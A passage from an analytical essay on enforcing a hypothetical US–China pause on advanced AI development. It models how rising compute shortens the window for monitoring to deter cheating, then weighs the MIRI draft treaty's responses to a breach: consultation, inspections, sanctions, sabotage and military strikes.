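The temptation is ln[(3.2 − 1.0) ÷ (2.5 − 1.0)] = 0.383, where ln is the natural logarithm. Dividing by 12 months gives 0.032 findings a month, or one every 31 months on average. Monitoring also costs money. Each country values a pause 1.5 points more than a race, and monitoring that produces one finding a month would cost each country 27 points, so neither will pay for more than 1.5 ÷ 27 = 0.056 findings a month.

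At the start there is room between 0.032 and 0.056. But companies keep installing chips during the pause, and in this example computing power doubles every six months. A country that starts cheating later can therefore catch up faster, even though the gap between the two countries' models has not changed.

| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Findings needed per month | Worth paying for? |
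|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | No |

In this example, the countries can sustain cooperation until month 18.9. If monitoring costs half as much, they can sustain it until month 31.8. By then, the pause would end before a country that cheated could catch up, so the model no longer applies. If monitoring costs twice as much, the agreement cannot start.

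The dates also depend on other assumptions. If computing power doubles every three months, the limit falls to month 10.9. A follower with as much computing power as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months, too fast for an agreement at the original monitoring cost. If both countries also commit to the same safety research and can verify it, however, cooperation becomes more valuable and could last until month 25.5. The MIRI draft's option of capping yearly chip production would also help by slowing the growth in computing power that shortens the window.

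Even a deterrent that works in this model leaves a large risk, which is a poor result for anyone who believes that one secret project could kill everybody. At the minimum rate, a country that cheated anyway would have a 68 percent chance of succeeding. To catch nine cheats out of ten within 12 months, monitors would need about 0.19 findings a month, more than three times what the two countries would pay for.

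The model also counts the money spent on monitoring but not the military secrets that monitoring exposes, which Coe and Vaynman consider the main obstacle. It treats being overtaken as a strategic defeat, although in Gan's own example a leader that resumed work on schedule would still be the first to build AI better than the top human experts. The specific numbers of months it produces therefore deserve little weight. The more general result, that a growing supply of chips shortens the time to respond, depends less on the chosen payoffs. Baker's advice to prepare for quick detection would become more important with every year of a pause.

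### Responding to a breach

If American satellites detected as much unexplained heat from an industrial site in China as 10,000 H100s would produce, the MIRI draft would require the United States to first tell China of its concern. China would have 36 hours to acknowledge the message and five days to explain. Consultation carries the least risk of escalation, but it reveals some of what American satellites can detect and gives a government that has broken the agreement time to prepare an answer. The chips could also pass the cap of 10²⁴ FLOP in three days, before the explanation was due. That delay is tolerable only if a dangerous model needs much more training than the cap allows. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP, for example, would take the same site almost ten months.

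If the explanation was unconvincing, the United States could ask for a challenge inspection, which China could veto. China might veto it to protect other military secrets at the site, but the United States might take the veto as proof of guilt, as many governments did when Saddam Hussein obstructed inspectors in Iraq.

The council could also order closer monitoring, make a violator give up chips or call for sanctions, but again only with China's consent. The United States could restrict trade, freeze assets or refuse visas on its own. China could retaliate, for instance by cutting off rare earth exports, and a trade war could end the cooperation that inspections depend on. Sanctions also take time to have an effect, and Iran kept adding centrifuges for years while under them.

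In Gan's model, a government responds to cheating by resuming development. This requires no vote or attack, but it restarts the race that the agreement was meant to prevent, perhaps with both sides in a greater hurry. The threat works only if the government would rather race than wait, as it would in the main example, where racing is worth 1.0 and waiting 0.6. The threat is less believable the more a government fears the technology. Gan also tries a more dangerous scenario, based on the AI Futures Project's figures, in which a race from the start of the pause has an 80 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. The leader would then rather let the other side cheat than join in, so its threat is not credible for the first six months, until safety research has made a race less deadly. Monitoring becomes too expensive soon afterwards, which leaves about four months in which the agreement can hold.

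The remaining option is to disrupt the project directly. The MIRI draft would permit "Protective Actions", which include cyber sabotage, the seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres. Governments would have to try other measures first, unless time was short. They would also have to limit harm to civilians, publish their reasons and stop once the danger had passed. Scher and colleagues say that this threat is central to the agreement and that stating it in advance makes it a better deterrent.

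Some strategists would rely on sabotage even without a treaty. Hatz describes a proposal called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which each power does not try to build superintelligence because it expects its rivals to sabotage the attempt. One precedent is Stuxnet, a computer program that destroyed Iranian centrifuges around 2010. The United States and Israel reportedly created it. Sabotage is easier to deny than an air strike and less likely to kill people. But malicious software can spread beyond its target, and a government that finds it in its networks may blame the wrong country or mistake it for the start of a wider attack.

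Military strikes are the most dangerous way to enforce a limit. The draft's precedents are attacks on Iraq and Iran, neither of which had nuclear weapons, whereas China and the United States could each retaliate with them. The draft says that parties will not treat a measured strike as provocation, but a government whose data centre had just been bombed might not feel bound by that. The legal basis is also doubtful, because the draft relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter. That right applies "if an armed attack occurs", and training a model is not an armed attack. Strikes can also end inspections, as they did in Iran.

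Each government would judge for itself whether its evidence was credible before it carried out a strike. It could be wrong, since the heat at the industrial site might have come from an aluminium smelter. The council would review each strike afterwards, but if the United States or China had carried it out, that country could veto any finding that it was unjustified.
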